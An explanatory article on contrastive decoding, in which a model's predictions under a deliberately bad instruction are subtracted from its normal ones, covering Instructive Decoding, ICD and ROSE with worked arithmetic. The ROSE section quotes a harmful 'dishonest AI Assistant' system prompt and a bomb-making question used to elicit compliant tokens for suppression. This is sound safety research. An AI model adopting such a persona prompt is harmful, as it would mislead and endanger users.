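# Contrasting a Language Model's Predictions With and Without a Disturbing Instruction

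## What does it mean to contrast a model's output with and without a disturbing instruction?

Contrasting with a disturbing instruction is a technique for improving a language model's text without retraining it. At each step of writing, the same model predicts what comes next twice, once from the normal prompt and once from a prompt written to make it perform badly. A short calculation then counts the second prediction against the first, so that words the bad prompt favours become less likely. Much of the computation therefore goes into deliberately poor predictions. Versions have been proposed to make models follow instructions more closely, make their replies safer, and stop them from describing objects that are not in a picture. Researchers still disagree about why the technique helps when it does.

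### How a model chooses its next word

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. In their example the text so far is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one of these, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it picked "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The software repeats this loop a few hundred times to produce a full answer.

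A language model first gives each possible next token a raw score called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. A token whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and a token whose logit is three points higher is about 20 times as probable. A modest change to the logits can therefore change which token is most probable.

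Decoding uses these numbers to choose a token. Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token, so in the example it writes "all" every time. Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to its probability, so it writes "all" 44% of the time and "that" 8% of the time. Greedy decoding gives the same output each time but tends to repeat itself in long texts. Sampling gives more variety but sometimes draws a poor token, which the model must then continue from.

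### Prompts, instruction tuning and hallucination

The prompt is the text a model receives before it starts to write. Many applications begin the prompt with a system prompt, a standing passage that the user does not write. It might tell the model to be helpful and avoid harmful content, for instance. The model responds to a prompt by predicting the next token, as it does with any other text. Jurafsky and Martin explain that a question makes its answer a probable continuation because the training text contains many answers following questions.

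Developers strengthen this effect with instruction tuning. After training a model on enormous amounts of ordinary text, they train it further on instructions paired with suitable responses. The model then more or less follows the instructions in its prompt. To some degree, it also follows instructions to do badly, which the methods discussed here depend on.

Hallucination is fluent output that the image, the source text or the facts do not support. It is a particular problem in vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) show a model a photograph of a table set with Asian dishes. The model correctly names the spoons, the table and the cups, but also mentions a person seated nearby who is not in the picture. The researchers attribute this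 error to how often people and tables appear together in the training images.

### Subtracting a worse model

The older form of contrast uses two models. In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) paired a large model with a small one from the same family, in one case with about a hundredth as many parameters, and subtracted the small model's predictions from the large one's. They had noticed that the usual faults of large models, such as repetition and drifting off topic, are worse in small ones. The subtraction lowers the scores of tokens that both models rate highly, which favours tokens that only the large model rates highly. In their illustration, the text has already mentioned "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", and the large model puts much of its probability on repeating them. The correct continuation, "1961", has a probability of only 0.1 but scores well above them after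 the subtraction.

Small models also predict many things correctly, including grammar, and subtracting their predictions indiscriminately would lower the scores of correct tokens. Li and colleagues therefore allowed only tokens to which the large model already assigns a relatively high probability. Most later methods copied this rule.

A year earlier, in *DExperts* (2021), Liu, Sap and colleagues had used contrast to reduce toxic language. They trained one copy of the model GPT-2 on online comments that human annotators had marked as toxic, and another on comments that no annotator had. At each step they subtracted the toxic copy's logits from the non-toxic copy's and added the difference to the original model's logits. Given the opening "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", the toxic copy favours "her" over "his", so the adjustment shifts probability towards "his". According to an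 automatic toxicity classifier, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 52% to about 13%. A replication study, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), tested the method again with the original toxic and non-toxic models.

One variant in *DExperts* is closer to the methods discussed here because it drops the non-toxic copy and contrasts the original model with the toxic copy alone. Toxicity still fell a long way, to 19%, but the text became noticeably less fluent. Liu and colleagues suspected that this contrast was less effective. A likely reason is that the toxic copy had also learned to write like an internet commenter. The non-toxic copy shares that style, so the style largely cancels out when the two copies are contrasted. Without the non-toxic copy, the subtraction acts on every difference between the toxic copy and the original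 model, including style. A bad prompt may cause the same problem by changing much more about a model's predictions than the fault it is meant to expose.

### Subtracting the same model under a worse prompt

Using two models is awkward because someone has to train the bad one or find a small relative of the good one, and then keep both in memory. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Instructive Decoding*, named this as the main limit on contrastive decoding and proposed keeping one model and changing its prompt. The normal pass runs the model on the normal prompt and gives each token a score z, while the disturbed pass runs it on the disturbing instruction and gives each token a score z'. Decoding then uses a combination of the two scores.

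Both passes receive the same reply so far, and the method adds each chosen token to the end of both copies. The disturbed pass therefore only scores the next token of a reply that the contrast has already shaped, and never writes a bad answer of its own for the method to steer away from. If the reply has begun with a refusal, for example, the disturbed pass scores ways to continue the refusal.

Before Kim and colleagues, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, compared a model's ordinary word probabilities with those it produced when the input was preceded by a line such as "The following text contains" and a description of some undesirable quality. Their method lowered the probability of words that the added line made more probable, and in its simplest version left all other probabilities unchanged. Li and colleagues had also described using one model in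 both the stronger and weaker roles, with the weaker role given only the end of the prompt. From 2023, the range of uses for this kind of contrast changed.

Kim and colleagues' method for instruction following, Instructive Decoding (ID), uses what they called noisy instructions. The most effective overall was an "opposite" instruction, which begins "Always respond with the opposite of what you're asked." It replaces the real instruction, while the input stays the same.

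For images, Wang and colleagues developed Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD), which keeps the user's question unchanged and puts a role in front of it, such as "You are a confused object detector".

*ROSE Doesn't Do That* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses reverse prompt contrastive decoding (ROSE) for safety. It replaces the system prompt with a harmful one that begins "You are a flattering, unhelpful, disrespectful, and dishonest AI Assistant". When asked for bomb-making instructions, a model with that prompt gives higher scores to tokens that begin a compliant answer. Subtracting those scores is meant to leave a refusal with the highest score.

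The three methods also differ in how they pick a token from the scores. ID mostly uses greedy decoding and ROSE also takes the top token, but the ICD experiments use sampling. This difference matters for explaining the gains on images.

### Good prompts, negative prompts and distorted images

Writing a better prompt is a simpler way to improve a model's answers. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes prompt engineering, which changes what goes into the model, from decoding, which works on the predictions that come out. Anyone can type a better prompt into a chat window, but contrast needs the model's scores for its candidate tokens, which commercial services may withhold or give only in part. When Liu and colleagues applied their method to a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's interface showed them only the top 100 tokens at each step.

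A good system prompt can account for most of the improvement that seems to come from the contrast. Zhong and colleagues tested a small model, Alpaca-7B, on 200 harmful questions, with ChatGPT judging the replies. The model's safety score was 25 with no system prompt and 69 with an ordinary safety-minded one. Contrasting that prompt with the harmful one raised the score to 76.5. The contrast itself added only the last 7.5 points, so any fair test of such a method has to start from a model that already has a sensible prompt.

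People can't reliably predict a prompt's effect on the scores from how it reads. Wang and colleagues gave their vision-language model encouraging roles as well as confusing ones, for example telling it that it was an object detector that should recognise every different object. The encouraging roles also made it hallucinate more than the plain question did, though less than the confusing roles.

Classifier-free guidance is closely related to the three methods. It began in image generation, and Sanchez and colleagues applied it to language models in 2023. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) describes running the model once with the prompt and once without it, then amplifying the difference the prompt made. Users can also supply a "negative prompt" describing traits they do not want, which makes the method nearly the same as contrasting with a disturbing instruction.

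A method for models that take images can also leave the instruction unchanged and disturb the image, which text-only methods such as ID and ROSE cannot do. Leng, Zhang and colleagues introduced one such method, Visual Contrastive Decoding, in the 2023 paper *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*. It asks the same question in a second pass, with random noise added to the image. Their example is a photograph of a black banana. With the clear image, the logit for "black" is 16.72 and the logit for "yellow" is 11.27. With the noisy image, "black" drops to 12.57 and "yellow" rises to 14.74, because the model now relies mostly on the fact that bananas are usually yellow. Contrasting the two passes therefore lowers "yellow" relative to "black". The model already favoured "black" with the clear image, so the example shows the direction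 of the adjustment rather than a corrected mistake. ICD aims at the same kind of error but disturbs the instruction, which avoids having to process the image.

### The shared assumption

All three methods assume that the bad prompt brings out errors the model is already inclined to make. Wang and colleagues call their strategy "highlight and then detach" because the confusing role makes the hallucinated objects stand out and the subtraction then removes them. Zhong and colleagues describe drawing out harmful output to suppress it. Kim and colleagues draw on the anchoring effect from psychology, in which an early piece of information skews later judgements, and they also expect the comparison to expose biases that the model has under its normal instruction.

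Experiments support part of this assumption. Under ROSE's harmful prompt alone, Alpaca-7B's safety score on the 200 questions fell from 69 to 24. With a negative role in front of the question, the vision-language model in the ICD experiments more often invented objects that are common in its training images or that tend to appear beside objects actually in the picture. These results show that the bad prompts produce more errors. The assumption is narrower. It is that when the normal pass is about to produce a wrong token, the disturbed pass favours that same token more strongly than the right one.

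That can fail in several ways. If the disturbed pass spreads its scores evenly, subtracting them leaves the order of the tokens unchanged. If it makes different kinds of errors, the subtraction penalises tokens that were not a problem. Li and colleagues saw this when contrasting two models. Replacing the small model with a very crude one based on word counts made the text worse, because the crude model made too many mistakes for the subtraction to isolate those the large model shared. Kim and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues report the reverse pattern for prompts, where the most damaging ones gave the largest gains, which is hard to reconcile with the result for models.

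The contrast can also fail to correct errors when the model follows an instruction to answer wrongly. Suppose the normal pass leans towards "yes" on a yes-or-no question. The disturbed pass then leans towards "no", and subtracting it makes "yes" even more likely, whether or not "yes" is correct. Later sections test the assumption separately for text, images and safety, beginning with the arithmetic that determines how much subtraction can change the next-token prediction.

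## How does the subtraction change the next token?

### One decoding step

Zhong and colleagues present ROSE as a short program, and Kim and colleagues' program for ID has almost the same steps. To choose each new token, ROSE's program takes the two scores, z and z', that the model has given every token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands. It multiplies z' by the contrast strength λ, subtracts the result from z and picks the token with the highest result. It then adds that token to the end of both inputs and repeats the process.

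ICD also applies a plausibility constraint, which discards tokens that are very unlikely in the normal pass, and then samples from the rest.

Because each chosen token is added to both inputs, the text they share grows while the prompts stay the same length. At the first token of the reply, the prompts can make the two passes' predictions very different. After fifty tokens, both inputs end with the same fifty tokens, and the next word usually depends more on the words just before it than on an instruction much further back. The disturbed pass's predictions should therefore become more like the normal pass's, leaving a smaller difference for the subtraction to act on. The effect is clearest inside a word. In an example from Li and colleagues, "unicorn" consists of the tokens "unic" and "orn", and both of their models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99 after "unic", which a bad prompt could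 hardly change.

There is little direct evidence for this drift. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, recorded the difference between the two passes while vision-language models wrote captions. For object names among the ten highest-scoring candidates, they found no trend from the start of a caption to its end. However, they used Visual Contrastive Decoding, which gives the second pass a noisy image, so the result may not hold for a disturbing instruction. Drift should also be weakest in object names, because a caption often leaves open which object comes next. It is probably stronger in word endings, grammar and sentences that are already heading towards one conclusion.

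### Two formulas for the contrast

Researchers write the contrast in two ways. ID and ROSE use plain subtraction:

z − λz'

Other methods use the added difference:

z + λ(z − z')

The added difference moves the normal score further away from the disturbed score. If a token scores 1.0 in the disturbed pass and 2.0 in the normal pass, the added difference at λ = 1 gives it 3.0. If the two passes agree, z − z' is zero and the normal score doesn't change. Plain subtraction changes the score even when the passes agree. At λ = 0.5, for example, it halves the score.

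The two formulas are nevertheless closely related. For any λ below 1:

z − λz' = (1 − λ)[z + (λ/(1 − λ))(z − z')]

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives (1 − λ)z + λz − λz', which simplifies to z − λz'. Inside the square brackets, the difference is added with strength λ/(1 − λ). The factor 1 − λ shrinks all the scores in the same proportion, so it doesn't change their order. Greedy decoding therefore picks the same token from either formula once the strengths are converted.

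Sampling is different because it depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. Software can adjust those gaps by dividing every logit by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps and makes the probabilities more even. Multiplying by 1 − λ is the same as dividing by 1/(1 − λ). Plain subtraction therefore gives the same probabilities as adding the difference at strength λ/(1 − λ) and raising the temperature from 1 to 1/(1 − λ).

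| Plain subtraction, λ | Where it appears | Equivalent added difference, λ | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | ID's usual setting | 0.43 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | ROSE, written replies | 1 | 2 |
| 0.7 | ROSE, classification tasks | 2.33 | 3.33 |

The same number can therefore mean very different amounts of contrast. A strength of 0.5 in ROSE is as strong as a strength of 1 in a method that uses the added difference. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, chose the added difference so that one setting would control the contrast and another the temperature, without either affecting the other.

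The higher temperature can make sampling much less reliable. Suppose the two passes agree completely, the top token has a probability of 99%, and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 1%, at one in a million each. Plain subtraction at 0.5 halves all the logits, which is the same as taking the square root of each probability and rescaling. Before rescaling, the top token's weight is 0.995, while each unsuitable token's weight rises to 0.001, for a combined weight of 10. Sampling would then pick an unsuitable token about 91% of the time, even though the disturbed pass gave no evidence of an error. ID and ROSE mostly avoid this problem because they take the top token, but the temperature may help explain ID's weaker results under sampling.

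### When λ reaches 1

The conversion fails at λ = 1 because λ/(1 − λ) is undefined there. Plain subtraction then gives z − z'. A token's logit is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that is the same for every token in that pass. So z − z' equals log(p/p') plus a constant, where p is the token's normal probability and p' is its disturbed probability. Softmax removes the constant, which makes the final probabilities proportional to p/p'. A token's normal probability therefore affects the result only through this ratio.

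Adding the difference multiplies a token's ordinary probability p by (p/p')^λ, where p' is its probability under the disturbing instruction, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. At λ = 0 this is the model's ordinary prediction. As λ grows, the ratio p/p' matters more, and in the limit the token with the highest ratio takes all the probability. Li and colleagues' original contrastive decoding ranks tokens by this ratio alone, so it picks the same top token as an unlimited λ would.

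When the two passes agree, every ratio is 1, and plain subtraction at λ = 1 gives all tokens the same score. When λ is above 1, the order reverses and the least probable token ranks first. Zhong and colleagues tested λ from −0.5 to 1.1 with Alpaca-7B on a safety classification test. Accuracy rose steadily up to 0.7 but was worse at 1.1. They attribute this to serious disturbance of normal tokens' scores, which the reversal would produce.

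Kim and colleagues varied the strength of the subtraction from −0.5 to 0.5, using a disturbed pass with no instruction. Results were stable between 0.1 and 0.4 and got worse above 0.4. Negative strengths, which add the disturbed scores instead of subtracting them, also made results worse.

O'Brien and Lewis found a similar limit when they contrasted a 65-billion-parameter model with a much smaller one on school mathematics problems. The large model alone solved 51.0% of the problems. When the difference between the two models' predictions was added at a strength of 0.25, it solved 57.7%, compared with 56.8% at 0.5 and 44.6% at 1. These strengths are equivalent to 0.2, 0.33 and 0.5 in plain subtraction. The useful settings therefore fall within the range that worked for Kim and colleagues, although the models, tasks and second passes were different. ROSE's settings are higher. The best strength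 evidently depends on how far the second pass departs from the first, so a value that works for one method may not work for another.

### A worked example

Wang and colleagues illustrate ICD with an image where the correct word is "dog" and the confusing role makes "person" and "fork" more likely. The logits below are invented for a similar case and include "zebra", which is very unlikely in both passes.

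| Token | Normal pass, z | Disturbed pass, z' | Plain subtraction, λ = 0.5 | Plain subtraction, λ = 1 | Added difference, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| person | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 1.8 |
| fork | 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| zebra | −3.0 | −6.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

Without contrast, greedy decoding writes "person". The disturbed pass raises "person" and lowers "dog", so plain subtraction at 0.5 puts "dog" first and corrects the mistake, as the method is designed to do.

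At λ = 1, plain subtraction picks "zebra". The normal pass gives "zebra" a probability of only about 0.3%, but the disturbed pass gives it about 0.01%, so the ratio between them is around 22. The ratio for "dog" is about 3. The formula picks the token with the highest ratio, however unlikely that token was in the normal pass.

The added difference at λ = 1 picks "dog" on its own. Its scores are exactly twice those of plain subtraction at 0.5, as expected from the conversion, so both formulas rank the four tokens in the same order, but their sampling probabilities differ. Ordinary sampling produces "fork" 9% of the time. The disturbed pass correctly marked "fork" as suspect, but plain subtraction at 0.5 still raises its probability to 10% because the higher temperature outweighs the penalty. The added difference lowers it to 3%. "Dog" comes up 51% of the time with plain subtraction and 72%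 with the added difference.

### How large an error the contrast can correct

The example works partly because "person" led "dog" by only 0.2 points in the normal pass, against 1.6 in the disturbed pass. In general, plain subtraction reverses the order of two tokens only if the token that leads in the normal pass also leads in the disturbed pass, by more than 1/λ times as much. The disturbed lead must therefore be more than twice the normal lead at λ = 0.5, and more than 3.3 times at ID's usual 0.3.

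If "person" had scored 3.0 in the normal pass, it would have led "dog" by 1.0. Subtracting half of the disturbed lead of 1.6, at λ = 0.5, would have reduced that lead to 0.2, and "person" would have stayed ahead by 1.7 to 1.5. The contrast therefore works best on mistakes the model was already close to avoiding. Correcting a confident mistake requires either a disturbing instruction that greatly exaggerates it or a higher strength, which brings the problems described above.

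The calculation treats correct and incorrect tokens alike. If "person" had been the right answer, the same scores would have replaced it with "dog".

### The plausibility constraint

Li and colleagues introduced the plausibility constraint to deal with cases like "zebra". It keeps a token only if

p ≥ β × (the probability of the most likely token)

where both probabilities come from the normal pass. They set β to 0.1, so a token needs at least a tenth of the top token's probability to stay in contention. O'Brien and Lewis write the same rule in logits. A token survives if its normal logit is no more than ln(1/β) below the highest one, which is about 2.3 points when β is 0.1.

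In the worked example, the top logit is 2.2, so the cutoff is about −0.1. "Fork" is kept because its logit is 0.5, and "zebra" is removed because its logit is −3.0. After plain subtraction at λ = 1, "dog" has the highest score of the three remaining tokens, so it is chosen.

Li and colleagues give a more extreme example. In their passage about Hawaii, the large model gives the token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion. The small model gives it a probability nearly 40,000 times lower, so "NetMessage" has the highest ratio of any token and would be the next word without the constraint.

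The constraint also protects easy and correct choices, such as "orn" after "unic". Both models are almost certain of that token, so its ratio is close to 1 and many absurd continuations score higher. But since "orn" has a probability near 0.99, any other token would need a probability of about 0.099 to pass the constraint. All the others together have only about 0.01, so "orn" is the only token left and the contrast has no effect.

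The cutoff adapts to the model's confidence at every step. With β at 0.1, no other token can pass the cutoff when the top token's probability is above about 91%. When the top token has only 5%, any token above 0.5% stays in. This is sensible if confidence is a good sign of correctness, but it also means the contrast cannot correct the model's most confident errors. If a vision-language model gives 95% probability to an object that isn't in the image, no contrast strength can remove it.

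The constraint matters less for plain subtraction at low strengths, because the token's normal score still counts. In the worked example, "zebra" came well behind "dog" at λ = 0.5. This may be why the published programs for ID and ROSE, which take the top token at strengths below 1, work without the constraint. It matters more when sampling, since even a small chance of drawing an absurd token adds up over a long reply.

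The constraint changes sampling even without the contrast. Setting β to 0 leaves every token available, while setting it to 1 leaves only the top token, which is greedy decoding. Values in between move the output partway toward greedy decoding, and Bendre and colleagues propose this shift as a cause of gains credited to the contrast.

### Which formula ICD uses

Wang and colleagues first describe ICD as subtracting one set of probabilities from the other. In the worked example at λ = 1, this would give "dog" 0.27 and "zebra" less than 0.01, so "dog" would rank first by a wide margin. However, "person" and "fork" would get negative values, and probabilities cannot be negative. Their full formula instead applies plain subtraction to the logits, with the plausibility constraint, and they set λ to 1 and β to 0.1.

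Taken literally, that version ranks the surviving tokens by their ratios alone, which would work badly with the paper's sampling method. Suppose both passes give one token a probability of 85% and another 9%, and the rest are too unlikely to survive. Both ratios are 1, so sampling would pick each token half the time. ICD would choose among the surviving tokens with equal probability wherever a disturbing instruction made no difference.

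Bendre and colleagues, who say they ran the official implementation, instead write ICD as an added difference, also with λ = 1 and β = 0.1. In that version, the 85% token would keep its large advantage. Wang and colleagues say their settings follow earlier work, but the two papers they cite use different formulas. Li and colleagues rank tokens by the ratio, while Bendre and colleagues describe Visual Contrastive Decoding as an added difference.

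The released code, PostMindLab's *ICD*, replaces the usual sampling routine with one that contrasts the logits of the two passes. Its documentation names two settings, cd_alpha and cd_beta, but doesn't give the formula. ICD more likely uses the added difference than the printed formula, given what Bendre and colleagues ran and how poorly that formula should behave under sampling. Anyone reimplementing ICD from the paper alone could produce a noticeably different method.

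### What the second pass costs

Contrasting a model with itself roughly doubles the computation for each token, since the whole model runs twice. Zhong and colleagues list this among ROSE's limitations. Contrasting with a small model adds much less computation. O'Brien and Lewis estimate that adding a 1.5-billion-parameter model to their 65-billion-parameter one increased computation by only 3.25%. In their experiments, contrasting with the small model also worked better than contrasting with the large model given a bad prompt.

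Memory use also grows, although the software still needs only one copy of the model. To avoid reprocessing the entire text at every step, a language model keeps a cache of intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed. Each token's results depend on everything before it, so once the prompts differ, the results for all later tokens differ too, even for identical words in the reply. The software therefore has to keep two caches, and both grow with the reply.

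In ICD's released code, the component that turns the picture into numerical features runs only once for both passes. Only the later component that combines those features with the instruction has to run again. Software can also process the two inputs in parallel, so on hardware with spare capacity the two passes may take less than twice as long as one.

Users of commercial models would also need the service to release the model's scores, as either logits or log probabilities. A list of only the top candidates is less useful. The list for the undisturbed pass will usually include every token that passes the plausibility constraint, but the list for the disturbed pass may omit some of them. The omitted tokens have the lowest scores in the disturbed pass, so the contrast should raise them most. The user would also have to send two requests for every token, and the service would have to continue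 from a partly written reply each time. In practice, the method suits people who run the model themselves, or the companies that provide it.

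## Why can a noisy instruction improve a text model's answers?

Kim and colleagues posted Instructive Decoding in November 2023 and presented it in 2024 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. Newer models have overtaken the ones they tested, so their explanations for the gains now matter more than the scores. They wanted to help instruction-tuned models with kinds of tasks that were missing from the models' training. Adding such tasks to the training data also helps, but people have to write them and the developer has to retrain the model.

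### Four noisy instructions

One of the test tasks is to rewrite an ambiguous question so that it has only one answer. The normal prompt describes this task and then gives an input, such as "What is the brightest star seen from earth?" ID's disturbed prompt keeps the input but disrupts the task description in one of four ways. "Trunc-shuf" deletes some of the description's words at random and shuffles the rest. "Null" deletes the whole description. "Rand words" replaces it with random dictionary words, usually just one. "Opposite" replaces it with an order to respond with the opposite of what is asked, and adds that the model never gets it right.

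Kim and colleagues explain the method through the anchoring effect. They expected a noisy instruction to pull the model's predictions towards plausible but wrong answers, so subtracting those predictions should push the model back towards the real instruction. Their conference slides present this as an equation in which following an instruction well, minus not following it well, equals following it better.

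### Scores on 119 unfamiliar tasks

The main test used Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of more than 1,600 language tasks with written instructions. Kim and colleagues chose 119 English tasks that their main models had not trained on, with 100 inputs for each. In 58 of the tasks, the model picks from fixed labels such as "True" and "False". Most of the others ask for free text, such as a title. The researchers used greedy decoding and set λ to 0.3.

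They scored the answers with Rouge-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and a reference answer, allowing gaps. Precision (P) is that sequence's length divided by the answer's length, and recall (R) is its length divided by the reference's length. The score is 2PR/(P + R), usually multiplied by 100.

Rouge-L measures word overlap with a reference answer, so a response that fails the task can still score high. One reference answer for the star question is "What is the brightest star, seen anytime from Earth?" A model that just repeats the original question fails the task, but its response matches eight of the nine reference words in order and scores 94.

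| Model | Parameters | Normal decoding | ID, null | ID, opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tk-Large | 770 million | 41.10 | 41.79 | 42.21 |
| Tk-XL | 3 billion | 45.36 | 46.35 | 46.69 |
| Tk-XXL | 11 billion | 46.01 | 47.29 | 47.43 |
| OpenSNI-7B | 7 billion | 48.05 | 49.04 | 49.47 |
| T0-3B | 3 billion | 26.58 | 29.33 | 29.46 |
| Alpaca-7B | 7 billion | 23.61 | 31.21 | 31.38 |

The first four models had trained on other tasks from the same collection, and the opposite instruction raised their scores by 1.1 to 1.4 points. T0 and Alpaca, which had not trained on those tasks, gained 2.9 and 7.8 points. Kim and colleagues conclude that ID is especially useful when a test differs from a model's training.

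Ordinary changes to the prompt had effects at least as large as ID's. Adding two worked examples raised Alpaca's score by 13.5 points, to 37.06, without any contrast. For OpenSNI-7B, switching between two layouts of the same prompt changed the normal score by 1.65 points, slightly more than ID added.

### Is it anchoring?

Most of the improvement comes from subtracting the predictions the model makes with no instruction. Across the six models, this null version produced between 62% and 98% of the opposite version's gain. Since it has no misleading instruction to act as an anchor, that kind of anchoring can explain only a small part of the benefit.

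A simpler explanation may be that ID amplifies whatever the original instruction contributed, even if nothing has misled the model. Subtracting the disturbed predictions with a weight of 0.3 ranks tokens as if each normal probability p had been multiplied by (p/p')^0.43, where p' is the token's probability in the disturbed pass. When that pass lacks the original instruction, p/p' is the factor by which the instruction raised or lowered the token's probability. A token that the instruction made twice as probable therefore gets a further boost of about 1.35 times. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this amplification directly by contrasting a custom system prompt with the model's default one.

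Kim and colleagues' main evidence for anchoring is a correlation. They measured how far the score fell when each noisy instruction replaced the real one, and how far it rose when they used the same instruction in ID. The more an instruction lowered the score on its own, the more it raised the score when subtracted, and the opposite instruction produced the largest fall and the largest rise.

However, the other three noisy instructions gave nearly identical results, scoring between 46.35 and 46.46 on Tk-XL, compared with 46.69 for the opposite instruction. Increasing the noise from one random word to 100 lowered Tk-XL's score from 46.46 to 46.11, and varying how heavily trunc-shuf cut the instruction produced no clear trend. The correlation therefore depends largely on the opposite instruction, which differs from the others in content as well as in the harm it does.

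The researchers also compared Tk-XXL's internal representations of the prompts. For word analogies, the representations formed a separate cluster for each instruction, and ID improved the scores. For keyword tagging, some clusters overlapped, and the researchers link this overlap to a decline in the scores. Yet with the opposite instruction, Tk-XXL's keyword-tagging score rose slightly, from 48.53 to 48.66. OpenSNI-7B's scores reversed the expected pattern, rising on keyword tagging and falling sharply on word analogies.

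### Which tokens change

Kim and colleagues also counted how often ID changed OpenSNI-7B's choice of token. In the classification tasks, the two passes had different top tokens 60% of the time, but the subtraction changed only about 7% of the model's choices.

This gap follows from the subtraction. If the disturbed pass prefers a different token, subtracting its scores widens the normal choice's lead over that token. Narrow leads are the easiest to overturn, and the tokens that changed were mostly ones the model had been unsure about, while confident predictions tended to stay the same. That may also be why varying λ between 0.1 and 0.4 had little effect, since small changes in strength affect only close decisions.

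In the free-text tasks, the two passes differed on only 23% of tokens. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the growing reply that both passes share. The low rate is some evidence that the disturbed pass's predictions move closer to the normal pass's as the reply grows, although free-text and classification tasks differ in other ways too.

### Why some tasks got much worse

ID raises the average score, but some task categories improve a lot and others get much worse. With the opposite instruction, OpenSNI-7B's score fell from 51.83 to 42.51 on coreference (working out which person or thing a word refers to) and from 43.33 to 34.56 on word analogies. The table gives the change in points for seven of the 12 task categories.

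| Task category | Tk-XL | Tk-XXL | OpenSNI-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability | +0.7 | +1.5 | +7.9 |
| Cause and effect | +2.2 | +3.9 | +5.7 |
| Textual entailment | +4.0 | +0.9 | +3.2 |
| Question rewriting | −2.5 | +2.6 | +5.5 |
| Keyword tagging | −3.0 | +0.1 | +2.4 |
| Word analogy | +5.8 | +3.3 | −8.8 |
| Coreference | +1.8 | +2.0 | −9.3 |

Kim and colleagues found that ID's wrong answers often contained words from the instruction, while the normal model's wrong answers tended to contain words from the input. In one coreference question, a doctor tells Jenny to eat more carbohydrates and exercise more because the blank would help her process insulin. The correct answer is "exercise", but OpenSNI-7B normally answered "diet", which also appears in the sentence. With ID it answered "trophy", which the instruction used only as an example of the required format. On another question it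 answered "suitcase", the other example in the instruction.

The design of the two prompts probably causes this. Both prompts contain the input, so the disturbed pass can give high scores to words copied from the input, and the subtraction then penalises those words. Only the normal prompt contains the instruction, so words from the instruction tend to gain from the subtraction. All four noisy instructions produced similar falls on coreference and word analogies for OpenSNI-7B, which suggests the missing instruction matters more than any misleading text that replaces it.

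The same penalty can help when copying is the mistake. Without ID, Tk-XL repeated the star question unchanged. With ID, it wrote "Which constellation is the brightest seen from earth?", which at least rewords the question but asks about something else. Its Rouge-L score was about 71, compared with 94 for the unchanged copy.

Kim and colleagues argue that such scoring also exaggerates the losses on word analogies. When asked for a tool used to spread things, the model with ID answered "spatula", which is reasonable but scores zero because the reference is "knife". The normal answer, "spread : knife", scores 67 despite ignoring the required format. A few examples can't show how much of the 8.8-point fall comes from the scoring, and the scoring doesn't explain "trophy", which is wrong.

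### Evening out the labels

Part of the gain may come from reducing the model's bias towards one label, rather than from better instruction following. Kim and colleagues plotted Tk-XL's predictions on classification tasks with two possible labels. With normal decoding, the model kept to the permitted labels but often predicted the same one throughout a task. With ID and the opposite instruction, its predictions were more evenly mixed on tasks where they had leaned towards "True".

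Subtracting the disturbed predictions could raise the score of a model that leans towards "True" on every statement. Suppose its normal pass puts "True" ahead of "False" by 2.0 points when the statement is true and by 0.4 when it is false, so it always answers "True". The disturbed pass isn't guided by the task and puts "True" ahead by 2.0 in both cases. Subtracting 0.3 times the disturbed lead from the normal lead reduces it by 0.6 each time. "True" then leads by 1.4 when the statement is true, and "False" leads by 0.2 when it is false, so both answers are correct.

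A fixed penalty of 0.6 on "True" would have had the same effect without a second pass. The benefit of the correction also depends on how many of the statements are true. If nearly all of them were, moving answers towards "False" could lower the score.

Kim and colleagues' test of ID on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, also supports this explanation. Tk-XL normally got 43.5% right, and ID with the opposite instruction raised this to 46.9%. Two variants left the question out of the disturbed prompt but kept the answer options. They still raised the score to about 45%, roughly half the gain. Without the question, the disturbed pass can reflect only a preference for certain letters or for options that look likely on their own. For OpenSNI-7B, one of these variants gained slightly more than the full opposite version.

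The results by task category also fit the label-balancing explanation. Answerability, cause and effect, and textual entailment mostly use fixed labels, and all three models improved on them. Balancing labels can't directly explain the smaller gains on free-text tasks such as writing titles, where all the models in the main test also improved. Separating the two effects would require a control that adjusts each label by a fixed amount and leaves the instruction unchanged. An older technique, prompt calibration, makes a similar adjustment, using an input without content to measure the model's bias toward each label.

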